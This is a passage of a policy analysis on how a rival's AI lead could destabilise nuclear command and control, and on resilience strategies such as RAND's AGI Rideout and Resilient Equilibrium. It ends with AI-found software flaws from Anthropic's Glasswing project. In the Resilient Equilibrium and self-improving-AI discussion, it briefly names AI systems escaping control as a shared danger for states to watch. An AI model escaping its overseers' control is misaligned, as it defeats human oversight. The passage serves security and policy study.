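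The United States is replacing much of this Cold War system. Hays thinks the work has received too little attention compared with the new missiles, submarines and bombers. The old analogue equipment is fairly hard to hack. Its digital replacements are faster and easier to connect, but they give intruders more ways in, especially where they meet older machines. The Pentagon is also adding many smaller warning satellites to the few large ones that General John Hyten called "big, fat, juicy targets" when he led US nuclear forces. An enemy would find it harder to destroy them all. But some of the new networks lack the strict certification that nuclear systems normally need, and Hays asks how much weight a president should give to their data. Several organisations share responsibility for the replacement, which makes such questions harder to settle.

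### Fear of losing the command system

AI could help an attacker find leaders as well as weapons. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) includes leadership groups among the moving targets that armed forces can now track by combining AI with phone hacks, drones and sensors in space. A government that expects a rival to kill its leaders, or to cut them off from their forces, can respond by planning to fire sooner or by letting more people give the order.

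Firing sooner means launch on warning, in which leaders order retaliation after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. They could instead ride out the attack before responding. They would then know it was real, but could respond only if enough of the command system had survived. The United States plans for both options and deliberately leaves unclear which it would choose.

The choice between launching on warning and risking the whole arsenal is sharper for China because its deterrent depends on a smaller force surviving a first strike. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. *بكين تدق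 ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an account of the same review in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, says the shorter timeline leaves Beijing with this choice.

The 90-second figure is a forecast of how quickly Washington could decide, and a faster decision wouldn't shorten a missile's flight. China would still have up to half an hour between launch and impact, though less if the missile came from a nearby submarine. A quick decision would help most against a briefly exposed target, such as a launcher that had just left its shelter, but the launcher could keep moving while the missile was in the air. The figure is better evidence of Chinese officers' fears than of American military capability.

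Fear of a first strike could affect China's choices. China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. An attacker would need hundreds of accurate warheads to destroy them all, which makes a first strike harder. But the silos can't move, so their missiles are the ones China would have most reason to launch early.

The main danger of launch on warning is that the warning may be false. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found they had detected nothing. The attack on the screens came from a training tape. The false alarm led to a conference to assess the threat, but not to the next stage, at which commanders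 would have discussed how to respond.

The officers had time to check sensors that didn't depend on the faulty computer. In June 1980 a bad computer chip caused another false warning. The Pentagon's guidance now calls for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A government that cuts its decision time to stay ahead of a faster rival may no longer have time to wait for the second source.

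A government can also delegate the authority to launch. The United States already has secret procedures for this, under which a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations if an attack disables the command centres on the ground.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows the trade-off. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of killing or cutting off each commander who can order a launch, and each commander has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering one by mistake or without permission. Assume these chances are independent.

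| Commanders able to order a launch | Chance that at least one survives an attack | Chance of a wrongful launch within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 88% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 97% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.5% |

Giving launch authority to the first few extra commanders brings most of the benefit, while each additional commander adds almost as much risk as the one before. The country also bears that risk every day but benefits only if someone attacks. It could delegate authority only during crises, but that is when officers are most tired and false warnings are most believable.

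Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an article on the security and law website Lawfare, expect that a frightened government might go much further. They are unsure that AGI could defeat nuclear forces, since the weapons are simple and hard to reach through a network. But if a country feared domination enough, it might:

- spread launch authority so that assassinating the president would not paralyse its forces;
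- build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals;
- hide a stockpile of weapons and threaten to detonate it where it stands, with the risk of a nuclear winter.

They call these strategies extraordinarily dangerous. A dead hand of this kind reverses the usual safeguard, because a broken link or missed message would cause a launch instead of preventing one.

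The argument is speculative, but some governments have already taken steps towards automating or delegating nuclear launch, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, it would launch "automatically and immediately", according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy. North Korea may be bluffing, since the threat helps to deter an attack on its leaders even if no such mechanism exists. Worried governments also have safer options, such as adding communication links or putting more submarines on patrol. But these cost money and take longer to arrange than delegating launch authority, which a leader can do in an afternoon.

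### Spying that looks like an attack

A state with an AI lead has good reason to spy on its rival's command system, because it wants to know whether the rival is preparing to fire, especially during a crisis. But software that copies messages from a network often needs much the same access as software that blocks them. A technician who discovers an intruder may be unable to tell whether it was there to copy messages or block them, and it could switch from one to the other later.

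The victim might respond by disconnecting part of the network and raising its alert level. The spy would then lose its view of the rival's forces just as they seemed to be getting ready for war. Each side's defensive steps could therefore look to the other like preparation for an attack. Hays's imagined war starts after months of cyber attacks, some of which map weaknesses in American NC3.

An intrusion is more alarming when spying is rare. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that its rival is preparing to attack, and that any attack would begin with an intrusion. If a peaceful rival would break in to gather intelligence only 20% of the time, finding an intruder should raise the government's estimate to about 9%. If it would do so 90% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 2.2%.

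An AI lead could have mixed effects on nuclear stability. AI that finds software flaws easily would let the leader break into more of its rival's networks, and the rival might come to treat each intrusion as routine. But the rival would know that it was probably finding only some of them. Each discovery would leave it unsure how many others it had missed and whether its launch orders would still get through. That would give it a reason to delegate launch authority or plan to fire sooner, even if it was sure that the intruder it had found was only spying.

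There is no well-known case of a nuclear power going on alert because it found a spy in its command network, so it's hard to judge how large this risk is. Governments would have good reasons to keep such a discovery secret.

### Conventional attacks on shared systems

In a conventional war, a state might unintentionally damage its enemy's nuclear command system, because nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. Strategists call this "entanglement". Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* is an early study of the problem, and the Atlantic Council (2021) counts it among the most important. For years nearly all the participants in the debate were American, so the Carnegie Endowment asked Russian and Chinese teams to study entanglement too. Their definition includes missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces based side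 by side, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons or their command systems.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) concentrates on the command systems. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear attacks on the United States but also detect conventional missiles in regional wars. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines that Russia attacks these satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past European defences. The attack would look to Washington like preparation for nuclear war. American communications satellites raise a similar problem. Hays notes that the AEHF satellites, which would carry nuclear orders, mostly carry conventional military traffic.

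*Escalation through Entanglement* sets out three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war:

- The victim fears losing its ability to retaliate, so it considers using its weapons while it still can. This is ordinary crisis instability.
- The victim thinks the attack is the first step of a nuclear strike and responds with nuclear threats, or even a limited nuclear attack of its own, to deter the next step. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".
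- The victim believes that it could still reduce its losses in a nuclear war, for instance by destroying enemy launchers, but that it will soon lose the sensors it needs. It may act before this "damage-limitation window" closes.

The second and third dangers apply even to a country that is sure it can retaliate. Entanglement could therefore lead either the United States or a weaker rival to escalate.

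An AI lead would make accidental damage more likely, because the leader's conventional forces could find and hit more targets in less time. Software that ranked targets by their importance to the conventional battle might put a shared radar or communications centre near the top, unless its designers had programmed it to account for the nuclear consequences. There might also be more wars in which this could happen. Goldstein and Salib think a country with AGI would fight more often in places where it didn't expect nuclear retaliation, because it would expect to win.

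Several recent attacks have hit nuclear-related targets without causing nuclear escalation. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 Ukraine struck nuclear-capable bombers at several Russian airfields. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) states that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. These cases suggest that nuclear powers can tolerate some such attacks. But the Ukrainian ones are weak evidence about a war between the United States and China or Russia, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow had little reason to think that a nuclear strike would follow.

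### AI inside the command system

A state that fears a faster rival may put AI into its own warning and command systems to keep up. Done well, this could make the state safer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the American company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a heat signal with those of past launches or notice that a sensor was failing. If AI cut the time needed to confirm an attack from five minutes to one, a president facing a 15-minute missile flight would have nine minutes to decide instead of five.

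But AI can also create false alarms and remove the independent checks that would expose them. Suppose that satellites and radars each have a one in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting an attack on any given day, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day about once every 2,700 years. Now suppose that a single AI program combines their data and has a one in 10,000 chance each day of reporting an attack that neither sensor reported. Leaders who relied on the program would face a false alarm about every 27 years. That is a hundred times as often as if they required both sensors to agree, even though the program is ten times more reliable than either sensor alone.

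Leaders could avoid much of this danger by continuing to check the original sensors, as the officers did in 1979. Hays suggests running several independent AI systems so that people can see when the systems disagree. That helps less if the systems learned from the same data, and developers of warning software have little data to choose from. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers must rely on missile tests, conventional attacks and simulations. An enemy could also corrupt the training data or feed false signals to the sensors.

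People may trust the software too much, particularly under pressure, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An incident outside NC3 in spring 2026 shows how quickly an error can spread. According to the Pentagon, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons, and American forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist quoted in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, said an analyst appeared to have used an ordinary chatbot to help write the report.

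Hays sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 by how much harm they could do:

| Risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Launching without human authorisation; launch-on-warning decisions based on models that nobody can check; advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it |
| Medium | Rerouting messages in a way that leaves out an important decision-maker; choosing which information leaders see first; helping to select targets |
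| Low | Monitoring equipment; planning maintenance; running training simulations |

The United States has not formally decided to use AI at the critical points of nuclear decision-making. In 2026, the military AI researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks, a defence website, that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear work continued, for example in NC3 cybersecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that the integration of AI is under way without the necessary safeguards, and calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

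These accounts can both be true, because AI can influence a nuclear decision without being part of the formal launch system. The Pentagon wants AI that combines data from satellites, radar and other intelligence to identify missile threats, according to Agahi. Officers might use its conclusions to brief the president. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point in Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. Even if a person makes the final decision, AI can change the information behind it, and a promise to keep humans in control of launches would not prevent this.

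The trailing state has the strongest incentive to add AI to its nuclear command system quickly, and it would probably have weaker models and less time to test them. Clubic reports that two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. But a state that recognises this danger may still feel that it has to match its rival, because it can't see how much AI the rival's command system uses and may assume that it uses a lot.

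A weaker state might also want to automate nuclear launch to help deter an attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a human leader would start a nuclear war, but an automated launch wouldn't depend on a leader's nerve. However, automation would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

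### Four questions for any strategy

Any strategy for living with a rival's AI lead could make these dangers better or worse. Four questions help to identify the strategies that would make them worse:

1. Does it touch systems that carry nuclear warnings or launch orders?
2. Does it shorten the time that leaders have to decide?
3. Does it make the other side fear for its ability to retaliate?
4. Does it push either side to use AI in launch decisions?

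If a strategy affects the nuclear command system, that is a reason for caution but doesn't always rule it out. A second warning radar affects the system, for example, but also makes false alarms easier to catch. A strategy should be compared with what would happen without it, since a trailing state that does nothing may become frightened enough to adopt launch on warning anyway.

The two sides may also answer these questions differently. A state may know that its new software only protects its own networks, while its rival sees a team of skilled hackers and a growing budget. The third question is about what the rival fears, so the answer depends on what the rival can observe and already suspects.

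## Can a state ride out a rival's lead?

A state that can't stop a rival from getting ahead in AI can still limit what the rival could do with its lead. The state can protect the systems it most depends on, prepare to repair them, and develop defences against new weapons as they appear. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and recommends making it the central goal of AI policy. Two other RAND proposals from 2026 apply the idea to US-China rivalry.

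### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) propose a way to reach a world with advanced AI without a disaster such as a ruinous war with China. They worry about an all-out race in which each government expects the first to build AGI to gain an overwhelming advantage, and so may see even a rival's ordinary progress as a threat to its survival.

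The term "rideout" comes from the nuclear idea of riding out an attack before responding. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller describes a looser use of the word, modeled on how the nuclear rivalry changed between the 1950s and the late 1960s. In the 1950s, bombers would have carried most American nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack on the airfields might have destroyed many of those weapons. By 1967 the United States had 41 missile submarines and about 1,000 missiles in hardened silos, and the Soviet Union was making its own forces harder to destroy. Neither side could then expect to disarm the other, so leaders in a crisis did not need to act at once.

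Frelinger and Mueller want a similar effect from two kinds of measure:

- The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient. This includes its laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers. A frightened rival would gain less by attacking them, and a partly successful attack would not stop American progress.
- It would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they emerge, so that a new weapon would not give its owner a long period in which aggression looked safe.

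Work from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, supports the case for new countermeasures. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the Pentagon's current programme cannot by itself protect the country from fast-emerging AI threats, because officials designed it before capable AI existed. A new warship or missile can take more than ten years to enter service, while the best AI models change several times a year.

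AGI Rideout argues that governments have limited influence over how fast AI advances and should prepare for several possible courses. It is not a plan to win the race or to slow it down. The paper compares the transition to shooting the rapids in a boat, where the crew can't control the current or see far ahead, so its main job is to keep the boat upright. In RAND's podcast, Frelinger calls time "an asset" because a leader who can safely postpone a drastic decision may find out later that it was unnecessary.

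The Cold War comparison is helpful, but it makes the strategy look somewhat better than it is. The superpowers reached the calmer late 1960s only after the Cuban missile crisis, so the transition was very dangerous. They also knew what they were protecting their forces against, whereas AI could keep producing new kinds of threat. Finally, both superpowers became more secure, but if only the leading state made itself resilient, the trailing state would have as much reason to be afraid as before.

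### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller's chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues includes reassurance, alongside deterrence by denial ("protect") and by punishment ("threaten"), among the ways to discourage attacks on a country's AGI projects.

| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Makes the attack likely to fail | Most of the cost comes up front, and the attacker can choose whatever remains exposed |
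| Threaten | Makes the attack too costly | The victim may not know who attacked, or the attacker may doubt that it would retaliate |
| Reassure | Makes peace look better than attacking | Reputations change slowly, and either side can break its promises |

Mueller calls protection "protect and preempt" because a state could also attack its rival's weapons before the rival used them. He warns that such an attack could start a major war. Reassurance might include technology exchanges, joint research or more openness about AI projects. A state could even deliberately leave its own AI infrastructure vulnerable to show that it expects to behave well.

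An advantage of protection is that it works whether or not the rival believes anything the defender says. But Mueller notes that it deters only if attacking is expensive. If an attack costs *c*, would bring a gain of *G* and has a probability *p* of succeeding, it is still worth trying when

*pG* > *c*.

Suppose sabotaging a data centre would be worth $10 billion to a rival, and an attempt costs $5 million. If better security cuts the chance of success from 50% to 1%, an attempt still gains the rival $100 million on average, before subtracting its cost. The defender has prevented nearly all the expected damage, but the rival still has good reason to try.

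A modest threat of punishment can change this. If the rival has a 20% chance of being identified and would then lose $1 billion, each attempt costs it another $200 million on average, so it is better off leaving the data centre alone. Without the extra security, the same threat would be far too weak to deter it. This is a good reason to combine protection with the ability to trace attacks, which Mueller considers clearly desirable.

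Other combinations work less well. A state can't fully protect itself and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it more capable of attacking. Mueller therefore looks for measures that support one approach without harming the others. Many kinds of resilience do this, which is probably the best argument for making resilience the base of a strategy.

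Resilience also makes coercion harder. Humpal, Noyes and Valentine (2026), in *Resilience Without Capacity*, describe the capacity to recover as part of deterrence, because threats to water, hospitals and telephone networks are less effective against a state that can restore them quickly.

### Resilient Equilibrium

In February 2026 another RAND analyst, Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposed a strategy that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He offers it as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It has four elements:

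1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects to hold back their progress. They would also coordinate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and show restraint in using their own new capabilities.
2. **Intelligence and awareness.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere. It would also watch for misuse and for systems escaping control, and improve its ability to trace attacks.
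3. **Continued investment.** It would keep developing and using AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
4. **Resilience.** This is the most important element. It covers the protection of AI projects but also much better cybersecurity, public training, disaster recovery and preparations to keep essential services running in a degraded state.

Mazarr would also preserve many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to use superintelligence against another country and go unpunished. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because both sides could retaliate, and that MAIM gets this backwards by making the threat to strike first permanent.

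His strategy depends on his prediction that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and be "jagged", meaning very strong in some fields and much weaker in others. Even a brilliant discovery would need testing, and a new weapon would need a factory. If he is right, no state would suddenly become able to dominate the others, so none would have to choose between attacking a rival and losing everything.

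Mazarr thinks a long series of smaller dangers is more likely, such as a new pathogen, an attack on the power grid or an AI system that escapes control. Resilience helps with all of these, whereas threatening China's data centres would not stop a terrorist who uses an American model.

He accepts that a single sharp threshold would change the situation, since one or both sides might then expect a strategic defeat. He also accepts that leaders could act on a mistaken belief in such a threshold, but he expects change to be so obviously gradual that it calms them. The missile gap suggests he is too optimistic.

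The two proposals have a lot in common. Both treat the period before superintelligence as the main problem, expect progress to be uneven, and want to make surprise attacks less rewarding. They differ mainly in three ways:

- Frelinger and Mueller want their measures to help whatever course AI takes, whereas Mazarr's case is much weaker if progress is sudden.
- Frelinger and Mueller make military countermeasures one of their two main tasks. Mazarr includes active defences and retaliation, but puts more emphasis on the resilience of society as a whole.
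- Mazarr proposes a formal pledge not to attack, which makes part of his strategy depend on what China believes and does.

A public pledge not to attack could help in the many crises where a government fears some loss but doesn't expect to lose everything. It could strengthen officials who want to wait, and it could discourage an attack by raising the risk of angering allies. But nobody could enforce the pledge, and a government that expected to lose everything would probably break it, perhaps secretly. A government with no such fear would have little reason to attack anyway. Mazarr regards the pledge only as a base for further steps.

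Shared dangers might make the pledge more believable, because two governments have more to gain from restraint when both fear the technology and not only each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between states and finds that growing risks from misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI could create conditions for cooperation.

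### What if the lead grows too fast?

Self-improving AI is the most serious problem for both strategies, because it might widen the gap faster than a state could adapt. In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, reported that AI's cybersecurity capabilities were doubling about every five months. At that rate, a country five months behind has half the leader's capability. If automated research then halved the leader's doubling time but not the follower's, the leader would be eight times as capable after ten months, and the follower would need another 15 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader had by then.

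It isn't clear that automated research would speed up progress this much. But even a much faster leader endangers the other state only if it can field a new weapon before that state is ready. If the leader needs *w* months to field the weapon, and the other state needs *s* months to notice the work and *r* months to respond, the state is exposed for

*s* + *r* − *w*

months. A negative result means that the defence is ready first. The figures below are invented.

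| Situation | Fielding the weapon | Noticing it | Preparing a defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | Ready 6 months early |
| AI makes everything four times faster | 6 months | 1.5 months | 3 months | Ready 1.5 months early |
| AI speeds up only the weapon | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | Exposed for 12 months |
| As above, but with most of the defence prepared in advance | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | Exposed for 2 months |

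Fast AI progress is dangerous mainly when it speeds up attack much more than defence, or helps only one side. A state can offset much of this disadvantage by preparing general defences early.

For weapons that need a lot of hardware, it is still fairly plausible that an AI lead would turn into military power slowly. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the largest military gains from AGI may go to the state that best reorganises its defence industry, which is partly a political problem. Mueller expects armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives.

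Mueller also wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s. That forecast looks less safe now, since by August 2026 Fist and colleagues had described AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. A strategy that uses time well may therefore have less time than expected.

Cyberattacks are the hardest case because they don't require a factory. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models capable of serious cyberattacks would be widely available within months. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, a defensive plan meant to last three years could be out of date before its first review. Nick Andersen, the acting head of the American cyber defence agency CISA, said in Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving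 OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026) that agencies relying on traditional methods could not keep up with the flaws AI will find. The FBI has since seen attackers using an automated tool go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

One good reply is that defenders can use AI too, and The Cipher Brief expects the advantage to go to whichever side equips its defenders faster. Another is that a state can recover from an attack even if it doesn't fix every flaw before attackers exploit it. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer from many intrusions, including ones that nobody has imagined. For much the same reason, the FBI's new 90-day campaign to help organisations defend against AI-driven attacks includes advice on how to keep operating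 during disruption.

These responses would not protect a state from a rival whose lead kept compounding in every field, because the state would eventually be preparing for the wrong threats. It would then have to rely on retaliation, including with nuclear weapons if it had any, or on an agreement.

### Recognising a dangerous application

Critics of MAIM at RAND doubt that a government could tell when its rival was about to reach superintelligence. A resilient state has a similar problem, because it needs to know which applications to prepare for. A secret program for tracking submarines might be no easier to detect than AGI.

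The release of Anthropic's Mythos model shows how hard responding to a dangerous new AI capability can be, even under good conditions. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, describes how the company judged the model's cyber abilities too hazardous for a normal release and gave defenders controlled access first. Although the company had found the danger and was trying to help, it and the US government lacked a shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. Hersman expects similar problems in biology and proposes a centre where government and AI companies can share information about threats. A state responding to a rival's model would get much less help from the developer than the US government got from Anthropic.

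But a resilient state can act on much weaker evidence than one considering sabotage. Suppose a rival's new weapon would cause a loss of 100, and a reliable countermeasure costs 1. The countermeasure is worth buying if there is more than a 1% chance that the weapon is coming. Now suppose that attacking the rival's laboratories would stop the weapon, but with a 20% chance of starting a war that causes a loss of 400. The expected loss from attacking is 80, so the state would have to be more than 80% sure that the weapon is coming. If the intelligence is wrong, a resilient state has usually only wasted some money.

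Staying reasonably close to the frontier also helps a country detect what a rival's AI can do. A country whose models are six months behind can learn this by testing its own models, with a delay of about six months. This is a further reason for the continued investment Mazarr calls for. The tests would still miss capabilities that depend on secret data, such as recordings of a particular submarine.

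### How hardening looks to a rival

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes each government's views of the other's intentions as extremely negative. Chinese officers who saw the United States scatter its data centres and stockpile spare transformers might conclude that it expected a war, or even planned to start one.

Cold War strategists faced a version of this problem. They generally considered it stabilising for a state to protect its nuclear weapons. Protecting cities was more controversial, because a country that could survive retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences in a 1972 treaty.

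Mueller replies that most protections for AI projects give a state little offensive power. This is convincing for protections such as backup generators and spare data centres, which could not save a city from a nuclear warhead. It is less convincing for some countermeasures in AGI Rideout. Interceptors built to stop AI-guided missiles might also stop a few of the missiles China had left after a first strike, and software that finds hostile drones might help find missile launchers.

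The White House's 2026 cyber strategy combines national resilience with offensive cyber operations, and Humpal and colleagues support both. Given that combination, a Chinese official might reasonably see stronger American networks as preparation for more attacks on Chinese ones. The United States could reduce this suspicion by starting with protections that could not support an attack, announcing them early and building them steadily in peacetime, since sudden preparations during a crisis would be much more alarming.

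Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival already feels insecure. Washington can control its own statements, but AI companies have a strong reason to make dramatic claims because such claims attract investors.

### Does resilience slow innovation?

Building resilience can slow AI development. Companies have to pay for duplicate facilities, researchers lose time to security checks, and money spent on backups can't buy chips. Mueller points out that these drawbacks look worse the more a government values reaching AGI first. Companies own most of the American AI ecosystem and may resist measures that benefit the country more than their own business.

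Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country should care about the net benefit of AI, meaning its benefits minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it across the economy to a later marathon. A country that lost the sprint could still win the marathon if it suffered less damage along the way.

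A country that gets advanced AI later could still catch up in total gains if it loses less to AI-related damage. Suppose that advanced AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. One gets it immediately but loses 40 a year to such damage. The other spends more on resilience, gets it two years later and loses 20 a year. After *t* years their total gains are 60*t* and 80(*t* − 2), so the slower country catches up after eight years. If it loses 30 a year instead, catching up takes 14 years.

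This argument works best if AI accidents are common and the sprint gives no decisive advantage. Eight years is a long time to be behind a hostile rival, which might use its early gains to coerce the slower country or increase its lead. The rival could also copy the slower country's safety measures. Jackson's argument is therefore stronger for economic competition than for military rivalry, although a country with frequent AI disasters would probably have trouble in both.

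Governments can reduce the conflict by starting with measures that are useful anyway. Fist and colleagues include resilience among policies that should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. Better backups for a water system, for example, would also help after a flood. More expensive projects, such as duplicate chip factories, need stronger evidence to justify them.

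A larger practical problem may be that governments promise resilience without funding it. Humpal and colleagues praise the White House for emphasising recovery but accuse it of cutting the government capacity its strategy needs. Recovery from a national cyberattack requires officials who can coordinate many organisations and share reliable information, and they are difficult to hire and train after the attack has begun.

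### Riding out a lead from behind

Both proposals are meant for the United States, but China has a more immediate need to ride out a rival's lead. It could follow much of the same advice by protecting its data centres, hiding its missile launchers and developing countermeasures to American weapons. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and value the spread of AI as much as the quality of the best models, a view that fits his strategy well.

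Continued investment is the difficult part for China, because American restrictions on chips and overseas computing aim to keep it behind. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks. Mazarr's strategy would create the least tension if each side were confident of keeping up, and Beijing might reasonably ask why it should promise restraint to a country that is trying to stop it from doing so. Washington could answer that a larger lead would let it develop AI more carefully, but China would have to trust American intentions to accept that.

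Russia and North Korea have little chance of keeping up, so they would have to rely more on recovery and nuclear retaliation. A country without nuclear weapons may be able to do little alone beyond building resilience. Manual controls and offline backups don't require advanced AI, but modern cyber defence increasingly does, which creates a new dependence on foreign companies. According to Hersman, the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and its safeguarded version, Fable, on 12 June 2026, and the company restored access on 30 June. A foreign utility that relied on either model for its defences would have lost it for 18 days. Downloadable models are weaker, but no government can switch them off remotely.

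### Effects on nuclear command and control

Resilience can give leaders more time to decide in a nuclear crisis, but some of the measures in these proposals could do the opposite.

| Measure | Likely effect on nuclear command and control (NC3) |
|---|---|
| Backups for AI projects, power and hospitals | Little direct effect, and little reason for a rival to fear for its nuclear forces |
| Extra protected links for launch orders | Changes the command system, but reduces the pressure to fire before an attack lands |
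| Missile defences and better tracking of weapons | May make a rival fear for its ability to retaliate |
| Closer intelligence on a rival's AI | Fairly safe if aimed at laboratories and chips, but dangerous if spies enter command networks |
| A pledge not to attack AI projects | Some reassurance, though it does not cover nuclear forces |
| Continued investment in AI | May encourage both sides to add AI to warning systems |

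Protected communication links offer the clearest gain. A president who trusts that submarines will receive an order after the first warheads land does not have to make an immediate choice when a warning is doubtful. Fearon recommends redundant communications and secure control systems even with today's technology. Engineers would still have to test the new links carefully, since a fault could block a real order or help send a false one.

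Intelligence gathering needs firmer limits than Mazarr gives it. He wants the greatest possible knowledge of a rival's AI, and the most worrying systems may be inside the rival's military networks, where spying can look like preparation for an attack. A government could rule out entering those networks, but it would then know less about the systems it feared most.

RAND notes that in November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a small safeguard against the pressure to automate launches, but it does not stop either side from using AI to analyse warnings, and it does not include any other nuclear power. A few more buried communication lines could make North Korea's threat of automatic launch less necessary, because its leaders could expect to be able to give an order after an attack.

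## What has to be hardened, and how would recovery work?

A state that intends to withstand a rival's AI lead needs to protect four kinds of system: the data centres that train and run its AI, essential civilian services, the networks its armed forces use in combat, and its nuclear command system (NC3). Engineers can harden each system, spread it over several sites, add redundancy (spare capacity that takes over when something fails), or prepare to repair it quickly.

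Faster recovery can often make up for weaker defences. If attackers put a service out of action *f* times a year and each outage lasts *T* days, the service is down for *fT* days a year. A water company with two five-day outages a year loses ten days. If AI helps attackers succeed six times a year instead of twice, the company can keep the total at ten days by cutting each outage to 40 hours. But faster recovery can't make a stolen file secret again, and restoring a nuclear command link the next day is no use if the order had to arrive within minutes.

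### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

All four systems run on software, and reports of software flaws rose sharply in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 published by 9 November, nearly double the total for all of 2025. Much of the increase comes from AI tools finding old mistakes, so software hasn't necessarily become worse.

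Project Glasswing offers the best public record of what happens to such flaws. Since April, Anthropic has given selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search important software for them. By 2 November it had reported 37,966 findings and published entries for 7,349 of them. After duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed, 5,276 remained, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only 217 of those were marked "fixed". Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report the other 193. In the previous two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

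These figures probably make defenders look slower than they are. VulnCheck, a security company critical of Glasswing, found 442 published flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic's list shows as fixed, so the list seems to be out of date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the list covers only open-source software, so it leaves out the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

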